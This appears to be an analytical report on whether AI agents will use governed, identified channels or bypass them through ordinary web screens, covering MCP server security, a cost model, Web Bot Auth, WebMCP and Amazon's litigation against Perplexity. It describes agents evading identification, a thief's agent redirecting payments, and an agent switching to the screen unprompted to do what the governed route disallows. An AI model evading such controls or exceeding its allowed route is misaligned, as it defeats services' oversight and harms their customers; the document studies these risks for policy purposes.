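The servers with OAuth had problems too. Zhou and colleagues found at least one security flaw in each of the 119 they tested. These were probably less secure than servers with OAuth overall, because the researchers couldn't test another 316 that had strict company access controls.

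*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth. A high figure was almost inevitable, because Padilla tested only servers that anyone could reach without logging in. More usefully, the 640 servers Padilla identified advertised 687 tools for running typed commands on the server's own computer, with no login required. Public websites rarely give strangers this kind of access.

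Padilla blames the way MCP developed more than careless individuals. Its designers first intended it for programs running on the user's own computer, where the operating system provides some protection. Developers later put the same kind of server on the internet, and the quickest way to set one up left authentication off. The first version of the standard, from November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers. Revisions since March 2025 have added detailed rules for OAuth, but many servers don't follow them yet. Padilla recommends making authentication the default, so that developers would have to switch it off deliberately.

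Researchers have also collected known security flaws in MCP software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists 53 across 45 servers, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 from public vulnerability records, most rated critical or high in severity. Neither paper compares MCP servers with ordinary websites or APIs, which also have many flaws, so the counts don't show that agent interfaces are less secure in general.

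Whether an interface was built for agents is a poor guide to how much control it provides. Google's calendar server checks that an application has registered as an AI agent and gives administrators audit logs, but it uses the same protocol as the server that exposed 5,000 customer records. A company that replaced its accounting screen with a server like the second one would make its agent faster but lose track of who was changing the bank details.

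## Will agents take the governed route while the screen stays open?

An agent that can do its work through the screen can also use the screen to avoid the rules that come with a dedicated interface. Chan and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2025. Agents were struggling with interfaces made for people, which gave the people and companies running the agents a reason to prefer dedicated ones. But agents might soon stop struggling, so there might be little time to promote dedicated interfaces.

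The objection is hard to dismiss because it starts from the argument's own first premise. Suppose a bank builds a channel in which agents must identify themselves and get approval to move more than $1,000. Those rules cover every agent if agents can't use the bank any other way, but if agents can do what they need on the bank's ordinary website, the rules cover only the agents whose operators accept them.

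### What has changed since 2025

Judging by their OSWorld scores, agents largely no longer struggle with short tasks, and people are using them far more. According to The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*, the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by nearly 8,000% in a year, presumably from a very low starting point.

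Websites have been much slower to build anything for agents. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reports a check of the 200,000 most visited domains for new agent standards. MCP Server Cards and API Catalogs, two standards for listing the tools or APIs a site offers, appeared on fewer than 15 sites combined. A site can have an API without listing it this way, so the count understates what agents could use. But an agent visiting a popular website will usually find only the pages made for people.

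Chan and colleagues were therefore right about where agents were heading. But there is still time to promote channels, because clicking still costs more than calling an API and agents fail more than half of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0.

### When is the governed route worth taking?

A simple model helps here. An operator takes the governed route when the extra cost of using the screen is greater than the burden of identification, limits and refused actions:

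C(screen) − C(governed) > *b* + *r* × *v*

C is a route's average cost per task. Identifying the agent and accepting limits such as delays costs *b* per task. The governed route refuses a share *r* of the operator's tasks, and the operator loses *v* each time.

For the costs, take Claude Sonnet 4.6's $3.29 per business task through the browser and $0.56 from a terminal, and assume that the governed route costs the same as the terminal. The screen then costs $2.73 extra. The other numbers are invented. Say identification and limits cost 20 cents per task, and the governed route refuses 2% of tasks, each worth $15 to the operator. The burden is

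0.20 + 0.02 × 15 = $0.50

so the operator takes the governed route and is $2.23 better off per task.

Suppose the price of AI falls 13-fold in a year, as in Epoch AI's estimate. The screen's extra cost drops to 21 cents, but the burden stays at 50 cents, because cheaper models don't make a registration form shorter or a refused task less valuable. With these numbers, the operator goes back to the screen after about eight months, which is one way to make sense of the remark about timing. A service that wants to keep this operator has to reduce the burden or make the screen less attractive.

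Making the screen less attractive may not take much. If the service blocks a share *q* of agents' attempts to use its screen, the operator loses *q* × *v* per task on average, which adds to the left-hand side. After the fall in prices, the governed route wins again once

0.21 + 15*q* > 0.50

or when *q* is above about 2%. So a service with fairly poor detection could still persuade most ordinary businesses to identify their agents.

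The calculation is very different for an operator whose whole aim is something the governed route refuses. Suppose a thief wants an agent to redirect a $500 payment. The governed route refuses this every time, so making it free and instant wouldn't change the thief's choice. Each attempt through the screen costs $3.29, and the thief makes money on average unless the service blocks more than 99% of attempts.

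| Operator | Extra cost of the screen | Burden of the governed route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business, at the start | $2.73 | $0.50 | Governed route |
| The same business a year later | $0.21 | $0.50 | Screen |
| A year later, with 5% of screen attempts blocked | $0.96 | $0.50 | Governed route |
| Thief | $2.73 | About $500 | Screen |

Discounts create a selection effect because they draw operators with nothing to hide to the governed route and leave the others on the screen. If 20 of a service's 1,000 agent operators are thieves, and 900 of the honest ones move to the governed route, the thieves' share of operators on the screen rises from 2% to 20%.

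That can help the service, because its staff now have 100 suspicious operators to investigate instead of 1,000. But it only works if the service can tell agents from people. Otherwise the 20 thieves are mixed in with all of its human customers, whose number the new channel doesn't reduce.

An honest company could also use both routes, sending ordinary tasks through the governed route and using the screen for whatever that route doesn't allow. Its agent might even switch to the screen without being told to, much as the tool agents on ServiceNow ran their own code when they had no suitable tool. The service would then have good records of the ordinary tasks but not of the more worrying ones done through the screen.

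### Can services make it worth identifying an agent?

Some services already offer identified agents better access. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify, an e-commerce platform, began authenticating signed agents in May 2026. Those agents qualify for certain actions and for higher limits on how many requests they can send.

The main standard for signed requests is Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. One author works for Cloudflare and the other for Google.

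Companies started using the standard before it was ready. The *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, which audits websites, lists OpenAI as signing its agents' requests and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures. Amazon's AgentCore, a product for developers who run agents, signs requests by default. Google began signing requests from its own bots and crawlers in June 2026, according to CHEQ. But Lumar calls the standard "still niche on the open web".

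Agents can sign their requests to ordinary web pages, so a service can identify them without moving them to a separate interface. This answers part of the objection, but agents don't have to sign. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* also points out that agents, unlike older bots, act for many different users rather than a single company. A shop may therefore learn from a signature that a request came from ChatGPT's agent, but not which user to hold responsible.

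WebMCP, another proposed standard, is meant to make the dedicated route more convenient. It lets a web page offer named tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. On a to-do list site, for example, the agent could call a tool named `add-todo` with the text of the new item instead of finding the right box and button. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that a booking site could offer a tool for picking dates, since agents may not understand a calendar designed for people.

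Hardly any websites use WebMCP yet. Lumar's *WebMCP* cites a July 2026 survey that found close to zero deployment outside demonstrations. Google is testing it with site owners in Chrome versions 149 to 156, and Microsoft's Edge browser offers it as an optional setting.

Wide adoption of WebMCP wouldn't necessarily make agents easier to govern either. Galilee, Papper and Galloni explain in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that the tools run inside the page and use the visitor's existing login. The website can count calls to its tools, which is more than it can do with clicks, but the calls still come through the customer's account. WebMCP mostly lowers the cost of the dedicated route, while Web Bot Auth mostly identifies agents. A service that wanted both would have to combine them, for instance by offering its fastest tools only to agents that sign their requests.

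Galilee and colleagues at Cloudflare also describe a way to reduce the burden on people who don't want to identify themselves to every website. A site that already knows a customer issues an anonymous token, and the customer's agent shows it to other sites as evidence that somebody has vouched for it. Cloudflare announced these Private Access Control Tokens with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. The tokens should make honest operators more willing to take the governed route. But they also weaken attribution, because a site that has trouble with an anonymous agent can't look up its user.

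### When identification leads to a ban

All these incentives depend on the service letting identified agents in, which Amazon often doesn't do. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. An agent that follows both rules can look at products but can't use a customer's account to buy one.

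In the model, this sets *r* to 100% for every operator whose agent is meant to buy things, even if the purchases are innocent. A developer of shopping agents then has the same reason as the thief to keep using the screen, and no discount will change that. The number of operators who avoid the governed route depends partly on how much the service refuses, which is a business decision as well as a safety one.

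The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for customers. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed to use Amazon's store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the dispute by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that Perplexity declined to send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier anyway. In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon alleges that the barrier held for less than a day, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

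### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She wrote that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

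On August 4, 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, threw that order out. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the steps:

1. The customer's own browser requests pages from Amazon and displays them.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
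3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and they never contact Amazon's servers directly.
4. The law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the assistant is a tool.
5. So the person accessing Amazon's computers is the customer, not Perplexity.

The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use an AI browser into criminals, as Ropes & Gray explain.

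The ruling is narrow. The court wrote that it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open what would happen with an agent that contacts a website from its developer's servers. That open question affects Meta's assistant, Muse, which runs on virtual machines in Meta's cloud. The ruling gives developers a legal reason to run agents on the customer's own computer, but doing so does not help a website tell the agent from the customer.

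Amazon asked the appeals court for further relief and lost again on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Neither decision ends the lawsuit, which went back to the lower court.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. The appeals court had noted that websites can still enforce their terms of service. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling relied heavily on what those servers do, so the accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon can prove it.

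A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. LinkedIn, the professional network, failed to stop the data company hiQ under the same anti-hacking law. But a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. The threat of such a judgment works on a company that can be found and has money to lose, but it will do little to deter a thief who can't be found. The law therefore has much the same selection effect as a discount.

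Amazon also still blocks agents by technical means. On September 20, 2026, it began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) also reports that Amazon is working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI.

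### What would closing the screen cost?

If agents avoid the governed route because the screen is open, a service could try to block them from using the screen. Amazon has some good reasons to want this. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that anything users share goes into secure storage. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

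The comparison is only partly convincing. A restaurant that refuses a delivery app turns away one company's drivers, but when Amazon refuses all outside agents, its customers can't choose who helps them shop, even though they could give the same instructions to a friend. The appeals court considered this loss of choice important, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". People with little time or poor eyesight might lose the most.

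Tighter blocking could also catch people who use assistive software. Screen readers rely on the same accessibility tree as many agents, and people who control a computer by voice or keyboard may not move the pointer as other visitors do, so a classifier could mistake them for an agent. A false alarm that delays most customers by a few seconds could lock these users out completely. The risk is plausible, but nobody involved in the Amazon dispute seems to have measured it.

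Services may also have competitive reasons to block agents. Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) records Perplexity's argument that Amazon's ban aims to stifle AI rivals. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product skips the sponsored listings. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. These facts don't prove that its security concerns are insincere, but a rule allowing services to exclude any agent they call unsafe would also let them exclude competitors by calling their agents unsafe.

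Several outside groups opposed Amazon in court. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and others supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

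Power could also become concentrated in the companies that check agents' identities. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, including 36% of the most visited sites. Cloudflare's 2025 decision to block AI training crawlers by default on new domains therefore changed what those crawlers could read across a large part of the internet. Blocking unsigned agents by default would push operators towards Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare helped to write, faster than a discount would.

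Galilee and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a future in which "a handful of stacks own discovery, identity, and payments", and say that Cloudflare's answer is to build on open standards. Open standards help because any company can check a signature without paying Cloudflare, but they don't settle who decides which signatures a website accepts. Even if a small developer signs every request correctly, big sites can still admit only agents from companies they have deals with.

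### Most agents, or only the compliant ones?

Whether infrastructure governs most agents depends a lot on who controls the alternatives to it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

Agents bypassing the governed route is hardly a problem in the first setting. A company that wants its accounting agent to use `update_supplier` can give it a credential for that tool and no login for the accounting website. The agent then can't use the website, however good it is with screens. But the company has to resist giving it a clerk's password when the tool can't do something.

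Shared rules can work nearly as well if operators who break them lose something they need. A wholesaler might admit only agents from registered buyers and suspend any buyer whose agent bypasses the system. Most buyers would comply, because keeping their account matters more to them than saving a few cents.

On the open internet, infrastructure could still cover most agent traffic, because most people will use an agent from a large company rather than build their own, and that company will decide whether its agents sign. If a few big developers sign by default and websites let signed agents do ordinary things, most agents will be identifiable without their users thinking about it. Perplexity and Meta are a warning about the second condition. Both are well-known companies that are easy to take to court, yet Amazon complained that neither company's agent identified itself.

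Infrastructure will govern only the agents that choose to comply if using the screen is cheap, websites can't tell agents from people, and identified agents get worse treatment than anonymous ones. Identified agents already get worse treatment than anonymous ones when shopping on Amazon.

How much it matters that some agents don't use the governed route depends on the danger. Chan and colleagues give the example of a harmful message that spreads between agents. If each infected agent would normally pass it to three others, and a service closes a channel that carried 80% of those contacts, each will reach 0.6 others on average and the outbreak will die out. Closing any share above two-thirds would be enough, as long as the infected agents don't switch to the screen. Having 80% of agents on the governed route would do little to prevent theft, because the thieves will be among the other 20%.

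A service can deal with some of those cases by applying the same rule to an action whichever route the request takes. For example, a bank can hold every large payment to a new account for a day, whether a person, a signed agent or an unsigned agent requested it. The thief's agent then gains nothing by using the screen instead of the governed route, but human customers lose some convenience, which a separate channel for agents was supposed to prevent.
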